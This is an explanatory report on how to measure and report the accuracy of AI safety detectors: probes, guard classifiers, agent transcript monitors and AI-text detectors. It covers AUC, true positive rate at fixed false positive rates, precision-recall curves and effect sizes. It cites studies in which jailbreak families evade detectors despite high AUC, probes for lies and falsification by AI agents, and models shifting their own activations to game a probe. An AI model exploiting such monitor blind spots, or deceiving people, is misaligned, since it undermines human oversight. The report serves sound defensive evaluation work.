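# Reporting the accuracy of AI safety detectors: AUC, effect size, test conditions and validation on a user's own data

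## What a detector's accuracy figures measure

An AI safety detector is a program that scores each item it examines. A higher score means the item is more likely to have the target property, such as containing a harmful request, recording a deceptive act by an AI system, or being written by a machine. Four kinds of detector are in wide use, and they differ mainly in their input.

A probe works on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest type, which multiplies the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) by learned weights and averages the results into one number. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very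 little computation.

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens a chatbot's prompts and replies. Meta's Llama Guard is one; *AprielGuard* (2025) lists Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard as others. Llama Guard's output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe" rather than a score, but *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from the probability the model gave to that first word.

A transcript monitor checks the record of an AI agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, in which a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and blocks commands that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise. Finally, AI-text detectors such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage.

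Most published accuracy figures come from the detectors' makers. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims that its product wrongly flags one academic essay in 25,000, and compares this with the one in 200 that its competitor Turnitin reports for itself. Outsiders also publish figures, including academics and Epoch AI, a research institute that tested three text detectors in the versions available in June 2026. Most people who rely on the figures can't check them. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* mentions the use of detectors to check student assignments and product reviews. Programmers rely on detectors too. Anthropic made Claude Code's monitor standard from August for new sessions on several paid plans, unless the user had already set another default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has acted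 against one seller, Workado, over a claim of 98 percent accuracy.

### Scores, thresholds and the table of outcomes

A detector gives each item a score and raises an alarm if the score is at or above a threshold that someone has chosen. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more of what it is meant to detect but also raises more false alarms.

There is no standard way to choose a detector's threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, study detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They set each detector's threshold so that only 5% of a calibration set of harmless prompts score above it, or 1% in a stricter setting. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a guard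 model named LLaDA-Guard, uses a threshold of 0.5 for one of its two main measures.

Sellers of text detectors usually set the threshold themselves and show customers a verdict, so the threshold is easy to overlook. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted that verdict as a miss when a model had written the whole passage. If it had counted "Mixed" as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on AI text that imitates a particular author would have dropped from 10.1% to 6.1%, with no change to the detector.

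Once there is a threshold, every item falls into one of four cells. The counts below come from Epoch AI's test of Originality.ai. The positives, the items that actually have the target property, are 297 passages in which a language model imitated a known author. The negatives are 495 passages that known authors wrote before 2022.

| | AI-written (positive) | Human-written (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
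| Flagged | 244 true positives | 19 false positives | 263 |
| Not flagged | 53 false negatives | 476 true negatives | 529 |
| Total | 297 | 495 | 792 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 244 of 297, or 82%. Some sources instead give the false negative rate, which is the remaining 18%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the detector flags, here 19 of 495, or 3.8%. Medical papers report the TPR as sensitivity and 1 − FPR as specificity. The FPR and TPR at one stated threshold form an operating point, here 3.8% and 82%. Teams that run detectors in live products tend to watch the FPR closely. *TWGuard* reports it because false alarms in the field had harmed the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

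Each rate is calculated from a single column of the table, while precision is calculated from a row. A model had written 244 of the 263 passages that Originality.ai flagged, so its precision is 93%. This is the figure that matters to a student whose essay the detector has flagged. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is 720 of 792, or 91%. Papers on guard models often also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.87 here.

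Precision and accuracy depend on something that TPR and FPR do not, namely the mix of positives and negatives. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, writes accuracy as a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of positives × TPR) + (share of negatives × (1 − FPR))

Positives make up 37.5% of the passages in the table only because Epoch AI's test used about five human passages and three imitations per author. The base rate is the share of positives among all the items a detector is run on in actual use. If 5% of the essays at a university come from a language model, the base rate there is 5%, and the same detector's precision will be lower than 93%.

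### The ROC curve and the area under it

The table describes a detector's performance at one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method from signal detection theory, shows its performance at all thresholds. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest.

Ten items are enough to build one. Suppose that five are positive and five negative, and sort them by score:

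| Threshold | Item with this score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | positive | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | positive | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | negative | 40% | 20% |
| 0.70 | positive | 60% | 20% |
| 0.60 | positive | 80% | 20% |
| 0.50 | negative | 80% | 40% |
| 0.40 | negative | 80% | 60% |
| 0.30 | positive | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | negative | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | negative | 100% | 100% |

With the threshold above 0.95 the detector flags nothing, and the curve starts in the bottom left corner of the plot. Lowering the threshold past a positive moves the curve up by one fifth, because there are five positives. Lowering it past a negative moves the curve right by one fifth. After ten steps it reaches the top right corner, where the detector flags everything. (With so few negatives the FPR can only jump in steps of 20 points, so these data cannot show what the detector would do at an FPR of 1%.)

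The AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative, and for a small set it can be calculated by counting pairs. Five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. The positives at 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all five negatives, giving ten correctly ordered pairs. The positives at 0.70 and 0.60 each outscore four, adding eight. The positive at 0.30 outscores only the two lowest negatives. The total is 20 of 25, so the AUC is 0.80.

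Measuring the area gives the same answer. Each negative adds a column one fifth wide and as high as the TPR the curve has reached at that negative. The heights are 40%, 80%, 80%, 100% and 100%, and their average, 80%, is the area. Flach interprets the AUC this way, as the TPR to expect from placing the threshold just before a randomly chosen negative.

Tied scores count as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, puts the whole definition in one line, with S⁺ for the score of a random positive and S⁻ for that of a random negative:

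AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

If the lowest positive had scored 0.20 instead of 0.30, it would have tied with one negative and scored above one other, and the AUC would have been 19.5 out of 25, or 0.78. A detector that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1, and one that gives all items the same score has an AUC of 0.5. The calculation doesn't use a threshold. This makes detectors easier to compare, but it also causes the measure's limits.

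### One detector, four figures

From here on, "the example detector" means an invented tool with simplified scores. Its scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) for negatives and another for positives, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. These two curves determine everything about its performance on such items. Flach uses the same pair of curves to illustrate ROC analysis.

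Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. For the example detector, d = 2.

*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives a formula for the AUC when scores are normally distributed. We divide the difference between the means by the square root of the sum of the two variances, then find the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the result. Here the result is 2/√2, about 1.41, so the AUC is 0.92.

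Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the mix of positives and negatives in the test. On a balanced test, with as many positives as negatives, the natural threshold is midway between the two means, at 1. At that threshold, 84% of positives score above 1 and 84% of negatives score below it, so the detector is 84% accurate, with an FPR of 16%.

An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of negatives has to raise the threshold to 2.33. The average positive scores below that, so the detector catches 37% of positives.

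The same detector, with the same set of scores, can have an effect size of 2, an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84%, and catch 37% of positives. Its maker could truthfully publish any of these four figures. The first three sound good, but catching 37% may well not be enough, for instance if the positives are attempts to build a weapon.

*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that the normal model is theoretical and that real data do not match it, especially in small samples. The mismatch can be large at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, one form of deception by AI agents, and measured an AUC of 0.979. Two normal curves of equal spread with that AUC would give a TPR of about 71% at an FPR of 1%, and about 79% at 2%. The probe's measured TPRs were 18.9% and 56.8%. The comparison is rough because the paper's FPR is based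 on single turns and its TPR on whole agent runs, but it suggests that the example detector, if anything, overstates how well a real one performs when false alarms must be rare.

### Three questions for a user

Someone deciding whether to adopt a detector wants to know whether its score ranks items well, how it will perform at the threshold in use, and whether those results will hold on their own data. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

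AUC and Cohen's d describe how well a detector ranks examples, while TPR, FPR, precision and accuracy describe how it performs at a particular threshold. Some makers publish both kinds of figure. *Safety Reconstructed*, for example, reports F1 at its fixed threshold and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking. Gao's objection to AUROC is that an operator actually deploys a score, a rule for combining scores over a task, and a threshold that may stop the agent or call in a human.

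Gao treats applying a detector under new conditions as a further problem, which he calls transport, and a figure from a single test does not address it. The miss rate of Anthropic's monitor, for example, varied from test to test. Anthropic first reported that the monitor missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In the August tests, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and 7% of attacks from a project with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic also changed the monitor over this period, so the different test items do not fully explain the different miss rates. Anthropic cautions against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were built to find the monitor's weak points. A company about to use the agent on its own code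 would need the miss rate for its own engineers' sessions, which none of these four tests measured.

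## Reporting AUC together with an operating point

The AUC is popular because reporting it requires few decisions. It needs no threshold, and it doesn't depend on the base rate or the scale of the scores. Only the order of the scores matters, so if two teams test on the same items, a reader can compare a probe whose scores run from −40 to 300 with a guard classifier that outputs probabilities.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test whether AUC depends on the base rate. They ran three simulated classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 items, changing the mix from equal numbers of positives and negatives to one positive for every 99 negatives. Each classifier's median AUC, taken across 1,000 runs at each mix, stayed the same.

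This holds only if the added negatives are like the old ones. The same team took a real test set for predicting which parts of an antibody bind to their target and added copies of the lowest-scoring negative. The AUC changed because the test had become easier. The maker of a jailbreak detector could similarly raise its AUC by adding thousands of recipe requests to the harmless prompts.

### What the AUC leaves out

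The AUC averages the TPR over the whole FPR range, most of which is of no use to an operator. Someone who can accept false alarms on at most 1% of harmless messages needs only the first hundredth of that range. A detector that caught nothing below an FPR of 1% and everything above it would still have an AUC of 0.99. Tehabsim and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who raised this objection in computer security and asked for the TPR at low FPRs instead.

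The AUC also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, even though the detector may flag many more or far fewer cases. Suppose the example detector runs at a threshold of 2.33, where it catches 37% of positives at an FPR of 1%, and an update to the underlying model adds 1 to every score. The order of the scores hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.92, but the detector now flags 9% of negatives and 75% of positives. If the update had subtracted 1 instead, the detector would catch only 9% of positives.

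Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to choose more extensive surgery when this probability is 10% or above. In a study of 894 women, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC as a measure of how well a model separates two groups, but hold that there is no AUC value above which a model counts as useful.

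### Two curves with the same area

Two detectors can have the same AUC even if one detects eight times as many positives as the other at an FPR of 1%. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers, each with an AUC of 0.8. We can call them the early detector and the late detector, after the part of the ROC curve where each does well.

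The late detector spreads negatives evenly between 0 and 1 and bunches positives towards 1. At a threshold t, a share 1 − t of negatives and 1 − t⁴ of positives score above it. The early detector spreads positives evenly and bunches negatives towards 0, so that 1 − t of positives and (1 − t)⁴ of negatives score above t. Eliminating t gives the two ROC curves:

early detector: TPR = FPR^(1/4)

late detector: TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)⁴

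The area under each is exactly 4/5, but the points along them are far apart:

| FPR | TPR, early detector | TPR, late detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 47.3% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 56.2% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 93.8% |

On a plot, the early detector's curve rises steeply along the left edge, then flattens and climbs slowly to the top right corner. The late detector's curve starts less steeply but keeps climbing, overtaking the early detector's curve at an FPR of about 28% and getting close to the top by 60%. The areas under the two curves are equal because the curves are mirror images across the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

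Which detector is better depends on the purpose. The late detector would suit a lightweight first filter that is allowed to send half of all traffic on to a more careful check. If each alarm stops a user's work, only the early detector is worth considering. Richardson and colleagues advise against comparing AUCs when the curves cross.

### Partial AUC and TPR at a fixed FPR

One remedy is to report the partial AUC, which is the area under the ROC curve over only the FPRs that matter, from 0 up to a stated limit. Richardson and colleagues set this limit at 10%, which gives a partial AUC of 0.045 for the early detector and 0.018 for the late one. Dividing by 0.1, the width of the FPR range, gives average TPRs of 45% and 18%.

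Richardson and colleagues use a further rescaling, due to McClish, that puts guessing back at 0.5 and perfect ranking at 1. With A for the partial area and L for the limit:

scaled partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (A − L²/2) / (L − L²/2))

The two detectors then score 0.71 and 0.57. A publisher has to state which version it is reporting and what limit it used, because a reader could easily mistake 0.57 for an ordinary AUC.

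A partial AUC up to 10% still averages over FPRs that many operators would reject. Van Calster and colleagues make the more basic objection that the highest acceptable FPR depends on the base rate and on how many positives the model catches. They would start from the harm each error does. The 10% risk threshold for ADNEX, for example, amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each malignant tumour treated. An operator who knows how much harm misses and false alarms do should reason this way. The publisher of a detector usually doesn't know this, and it differs between users, so the most the publisher can do is report the points on the curve that users need for their own calculations.

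To report an operating point, the tester can set the threshold to give a chosen FPR, as Tehabsim and colleagues do, and report the TPR at that threshold. Unlike the AUC, this result describes a setting at which someone could run the detector.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

When positives are rare, the common advice is to plot precision against recall across thresholds and report this precision-recall curve or its area, the AUPRC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says this curve is often more informative because, when negatives are numerous, a low FPR can still mean many false positives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ordinary AUC for the same reason.

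Saito and Rehmsmeier showed how precision depends on the ratio of positives to negatives, using a point on the late detector's curve where it catches half of the positives at an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it raises 500 correct alarms and 160 false ones, a precision of 76%. With 10,000 negatives, there are 1,600 false alarms and precision falls to 24%. The precision-recall curve drops, but the ROC curve stays the same. AUC and AUPRC can also rank tools differently. In one test, five programs searched a worm's genome for a certain kind of gene, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the highest AUC (0.886) had about half the AUPRC of one whose AUC was 0.772.

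Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing here, because anyone can calculate precision from the TPR, the FPR and the proportion of positives. A precision-recall curve describes a detector only at the proportion of positives in one dataset. Even the AUPRC of random guessing depends on that proportion. It is 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.01 with one positive per 99 negatives. They tried subtracting this baseline from the AUPRC and dividing the AUPRC by it, but neither gave a figure that stayed the same when the proportion changed.

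McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the AUC and AUPRC differ. If each positive's score is used in turn as the threshold, the AUC is 1 minus the average FPR, and the AUPRC is the average precision. In effect, the AUPRC divides each FPR by the share of all items that the detector flags at that threshold. A false positive therefore lowers the AUPRC more when it is near the top of the ranking, where the detector flags few items.

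The ten items in the first section's ROC example have an AUC of 0.80 and an AUPRC of 0.835, which is the average of the precisions at the five positives (1, 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.625). A negative ranks directly above a positive in two places, at scores of 0.80 and 0.70 and at scores of 0.40 and 0.30. Swapping either pair raises the AUC by 0.04, but the AUPRC rises by 0.05 for the upper pair and only 0.018 for the lower one.

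The choice between the AUC and the AUPRC therefore depends on which errors do the most harm, and knowing that positives are rare isn't enough to decide. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind and for uses where misses do the most harm. They recommend the AUPRC where false positives do the most harm, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive trials. Even then, they advise against it if fairness between groups with different base rates matters, because it favours improvements in the group with more positives. In one of their simulations, with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for AUPRC made the ranking worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups' base rates were close.

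They also traced the common advice through the literature. Of 424 papers that claimed the AUPRC is better for rare positives, 167 gave no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequently cited source was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which argued for looking at the precision-recall *curve* but did not claim that the area under it was the better measure.

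The critics seem right that rare positives do not inflate the AUC. But Saito and Rehmsmeier found a real fault, since the AUC doesn't distinguish the early detector from the late one. The TPR at a low FPR does, and it doesn't depend on the test's mix of positives and negatives. A precision-recall curve is a useful addition if the test has the same mix as real use, and the publisher should state the share of positives beside it.

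### High AUC and missed attacks in jailbreak detection

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much AUC and TPR diverge in practice. They ran four jailbreak detectors, which read a model's internals, on four small open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024. The attack prompts came from twelve known families of attack, and the harmless prompts came from real users. They set each threshold to a target (nominal) FPR on one set of harmless prompts, then measured the actual (realised) FPR on 500 others.

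One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. On Llama-3, its AUC for a family labelled SAA was 0.918. At a nominal FPR of 5% (3.2% realised), it caught one of 500 SAA prompts, a TPR of 0.002. The example detector, whose AUC is almost the same, would catch 56% of positives at an FPR of 3.2%.

This happens because a family's scores can bunch tightly together. An AUC of 0.918 means that, on average, an SAA prompt outscored 91.8% of the harmless prompts. To be flagged, it had to outscore about 97% of them, and almost none did. On Llama-2, the SAA prompts scored right around the threshold, so MTK caught 11% of them at a realised FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

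MTK's weak spots also moved from model to model:

| Attack family | AUC, Llama-3 | TPR, Llama-3 | AUC, Mistral | TPR, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% | 0.981 | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 0.984 | 95.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack | 0.960 | 86.2% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| JailJudge | 0.976 | 87.6% | 0.918 | 55.0% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.962 | 74.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% |

All TPRs in the table are at a nominal FPR of 5%. The 100% for SAA on Mistral was a lucky result, since the median over 50 random seeds was 30%. Two entries in the table have the same AUC of 0.918, but one has a TPR of 0.2% and the other 55%.

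The problem also occurred outside MTK. In 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUC of 0.85 or higher and a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, this was still true of nine pairs.

At a nominal FPR of 1%, the highest mean TPR over the twelve families for any detector that reads model internals was 41.6%, from a simple linear probe on Llama-3 with a mean AUC of 0.938. MTK on the same model had the highest mean AUC in the study, 0.962, but its mean TPR was 17.4%. A buyer who chose by AUC would have picked a detector that caught less than half as much as the probe at that FPR. At 5%, MTK did better, with a TPR of 74% compared with 68% for the probe, so choosing by TPR can also lead to the wrong detector if it was measured at an FPR the buyer won't use.

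The AUC is still needed to tell why a detector misses a family. On Llama-3, a detector called HiddenDetect had an AUC of 0.09 for SAA, so it ranked nearly all of these attacks below ordinary messages. Lowering the threshold would not make that detector usable. MTK ranked the same family well, so a slightly higher FPR or different reference prompts might be enough to detect it. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA, MTK's TPR for SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.002 to 1, while the mean TPR for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change lowered the mean for the other families from 0.472 to 0.095 and did not improve detection of SAA.

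These attackers were not trying to evade the detectors, so the TPRs could be lower against attackers who are. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt some detectors to models they weren't built for, and caution against using the results to rank detectors. Neither caveat makes the AUC a reliable guide to what a detector catches.

### When the AUC can be the main figure

Some researchers have good reason to make the AUC their main measure. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes to detect lies by language models, and compared types of probe, layers of the model and kinds of lie in the training data. They chose the AUC because they wanted to know how well a model's activations separate lies from honest answers. They do not propose deploying a probe, and they accept that a deployed one would need a strict limit on its FPR, which they leave to later work.

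Their results clearly support using AUC to study what a model represents, at least over the other measure they report, which is recall at a default threshold of 0.5. On one dataset, a probe had an AUC of 0.61 and a recall of 0. On another, a probe had an AUC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing, and a recall of 76%. The recall is reported without an FPR, so the 76% may only mean that the probe flagged most answers, honest or not.

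AUC can still mislead on that question. In one dataset, models falsely deny knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on other lies, using the activations that follow the question "Was your last response deceptive?" On this dataset, the probe's AUC was 0.12 in the deeper of the two layers they tested, which means it usually scored the honest answers higher than the lies. A probe of the same type reached 0.95 when trained on half of this dataset and tested on the other half, so the activations did contain the information needed to distinguish lies from honest answers. An AUC describes one probe with one set of training data, so a low value does not mean that the model lacks the information.

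The AUC is therefore suitable as the main figure for comparing probes or layers, provided the training data is stated, but not for deciding whether to use a detector. Readers tend to use reported figures for that decision anyway. With almost no extra work, a researcher can also report the TPR at a chosen FPR, using the same scores as for the AUC, if there are enough negatives to support that FPR.

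### What to report

A publisher of a detector should report:

- the AUC, as a measure of how well the detector ranks the test items
- the ROC curve, both as a plot and as a table of points, so that users can find the TPR at the FPR they can afford
- the TPR at one or two FPRs fixed before the test, with the FPR realised on negatives that played no part in setting the threshold
- the AUC and TPR for each type of positive, with the number of items of each type.

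Tehabsim and colleagues suggest an FPR of 1% as the main operating point for detectors meant for deployment, with 5% for comparison with earlier work. A detector that screens millions of messages may need a much lower FPR. The publisher should choose the operating points before seeing the ROC curve, because otherwise it can pick the ones that make the detector look best. For SAA on Llama-2, raising the FPR by about two percentage points raised the TPR from 11% to 100%.

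Results by type matter most when the positives come from an adversary. MTK's average TPR of 74% on Llama-3 includes one family of attacks that it almost never caught, and an attacker who finds this out can use only attacks from that family.

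## Reporting an effect size

Researchers use "effect size" for two quantities. One is the distance between two groups of scores, such as a probe's scores on lies and on honest answers, and it can be calculated without choosing a threshold. The other is the change a safeguard makes to an outcome, such as the fall in successful jailbreaks after a company adds a guard classifier. This change depends on the threshold, on the attacks, and on how well the model already resisted them.

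### From Cohen's d to AUC and TPR

Cohen's d, as explained above, measures the distance between the two mean scores in pooled standard deviations. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, gives the formula for the pooled standard deviation, s_p. With s for a group's standard deviation, n for its number of items, and subscripts 1 for positives and 0 for negatives:

s_p² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²) / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

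The larger group gets more weight.

If both groups' scores are normal with the same standard deviation σ, then d determines the AUC. Draw one positive and one negative at random, and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. This difference is also normal. Its mean is dσ, and its variance is σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The AUC is the chance that the difference is above zero, and its mean lies dσ/(σ√2) = d/√2 of its own standard deviations above zero. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x, we get:

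AUC = Φ(d/√2)

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the same formula for medical prediction. The TPR at a chosen FPR can also be calculated from d. An FPR of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean, so the TPR is Φ(d − 2.33). For an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is Φ(d − 3.09).

| d | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
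| 0.8 | 0.71 | 6% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

For highly accurate detectors, d shows differences in performance more clearly than the AUC does. Going from d = 3 to d = 4 adds only about 0.015 to the AUC, but at an FPR of 0.1% it nearly doubles the share of positives detected.

The table starts at 0.8 because Cohen's convention for behavioural research calls an effect of that size large (0.5 is medium and 0.2 small). A detector with d = 0.8 misses 94% of positives at an FPR of 1%. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls Cohen's values arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates with d = 0.1 could matter a great deal. Such an intervention would act on a whole population, where a small average shift adds up. A detector classifies items one at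 a time, so it needs the scores of positives and negatives to barely overlap.

Medical researchers have the same problem. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, which takes its examples from autism research, concludes that a d between 0.5 and 1.0 is not enough to make a measure usable for diagnosis.

Statistical significance doesn't show how much two groups overlap either. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* gives the test statistic as t = d√N, so a large enough sample makes any difference significant, even though the groups overlap as much as before. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can shift their own activations when a probe's score rewards them for it. Of 120 comparisons, 45 were statistically significant, but every effect size was below 0.5. (Half of the comparisons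 used Cohen's h, a similar measure for proportions.) For normally distributed scores, d = 0.5 means an AUC of 0.64.

### Scores that break the conversion

The formulas assume two normal curves of equal spread. The next table shows results for other shapes, using invented detectors tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

| Scores | d | True AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, from d | True TPR at 1% FPR |
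|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal spread | 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 37% |
| Negatives bunched (s = 0.5), positives spread out (s = 1.32) | 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 74% |
| Negatives spread out (s = 1.32), positives bunched (s = 0.5) | 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 1.6% |
| One negative in 20 from a group with three times the spread | 2 | 0.93 | 37% | 24% |
| One positive in five far above the negatives, the rest exactly like them | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4% | 21% |

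Unequal spread mainly distorts the TPR calculated from d. The first section's formula for the AUC, which divides by the square root of the summed variances, holds for any two spreads. When the groups are the same size, that square root equals s_p√2, so the AUC is still Φ(d/√2).

When the groups differ in size, the AUC calculated from d can also be wrong. Suppose the maker of the detector with bunched negatives tests it on 10,000 negatives and 100 positives. The pooled standard deviation is then close to the negatives' 0.5, so d is 3.9 instead of 2. The formula converts this to an AUC of 0.997, but the true AUC is still 0.92.

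The detector in the fourth row has heavy-tailed scores, so a few harmless items get extreme values. Its AUC looks normal and its TPR at an FPR of 1% is somewhat low, but at an FPR of 0.1% it catches almost nothing, while the formula predicts 14%. An operator who needs very few false alarms must set the threshold in the far tail of the negatives' scores, which the mean and standard deviation describe badly.

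In the last row, the positives' scores have two peaks. A probe that detects one kind of lie and misses the others would produce scores like these. It catches a fifth of all lies at an FPR of 1%, including nearly all lies of the kind it detects, even though its d of 0.58 suggests it is useless. The study of autism measures makes a similar point, that a small overall effect can hide a distinct subgroup.

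Real scores also depart from the normal model. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) asked 14 open vision-language models whether a scene was safe for what the user wanted to do. They calculated d for each model twice, from its TPR and FPR at its own threshold and from its AUC. The two values would agree if the scores followed normal curves of equal spread, but for one model, InternVL3.5-2B, they were 1.27 and 0.85. Under the normal model, its AUC of 0.725 implies a TPR of 7% at an FPR of 1%, but its actual TPR was 14.5%. The formula underestimated the TPR here, but greatly overestimated it for the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*.

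Allowing for unequal spread did not solve the problem. Barrios and Barrios also tried to predict how far a model's accuracy at its best single threshold would fall below its AUC, for 60 combinations of model and benchmark. Predictions from normal curves with separate spreads fitted the data in 20 of the 60 combinations, while predictions from smoothed curves drawn from the actual scores fitted in 55.

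The conversion is therefore useful for roughly interpreting a paper that reports only d. Anyone publishing results has the scores and can count how many positives lie above the threshold. They should also publish a histogram of each group's scores, which would reveal every problem listed in the table.

### The unit of scoring

A detector's d also depends on what counts as one item. Suppose a probe scores each turn of a conversation, with d = 0.5 per turn, and its maker averages the scores of 16 turns. The distance between the group means stays the same, but if the turns are independent, the standard deviation falls from σ to σ/√16 = σ/4, so d rises to 2. For the same probe and conversations, the AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.92, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% rises from 3% to 37%.

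This kind of averaging is common. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) averages a deception probe's scores for each token of a response into one score per prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train a probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one token with an unusually high score does not flag a whole reply. Readers can't compare a d calculated per token with one calculated per reply.

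The fourfold gain rests on two assumptions that often fail. One is independence. If any two turns in a conversation have scores with correlation ρ, averaging n turns gives:

d for the average = d per turn × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Turns of one conversation share a user, a topic and a style, so their scores are probably correlated. In the scene-safety tests, the typical correlation between scores from the same situation, after removing the effect of the label, ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 across the six benchmarks. Turns may differ from scenes, but with correlations in that range, averaging 16 turns would raise d from 0.5 to between 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 2 if the turns were independent. Even at a correlation of 0.26, d would stay below 1 however long the conversation was.

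The other assumption is that every turn of a positive conversation shows the target property. If the model lies in only one turn of 16, averaging dilutes that turn's higher score, and d falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If the turns are independent, averaging raises d only when the model lies in more than four of the 16.

Taking the highest score instead of the average is better for detecting brief harmful passages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a guard classifier that stops a reply as soon as the score at any token passes the threshold. But this gives a long harmless reply many chances to trigger a false alarm.

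### What to state beside d

A d is hard to use without its details. A fuller statement might read: "d = 2.0 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.5), 50 deceptive and 50 honest conversations, pooled standard deviation, scores averaged over 16 turns." The interval is needed because a test this small leaves d uncertain by about 0.5 in either direction. Readers also need to know whether the tester left out ambiguous cases, because excluding them inflates d.

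Anyone reporting d needs to state which standard deviation they used, because there are several to choose from. For the detector with bunched negatives, dividing by the negatives' standard deviation would give d = 4, and dividing by the positives' would give d = 1.5.

If a test uses matched pairs, such as the same question answered honestly and dishonestly, d can also be calculated with the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. This usually makes d larger, because whatever the two members of a pair have in common cancels out. An operator sees each item without its partner, so doesn't get this benefit. In the scene-safety tests, the model Qwen3.5-9B scored the unsafe scene higher in 88% of matched pairs, while its AUC over all scenes was 0.82.

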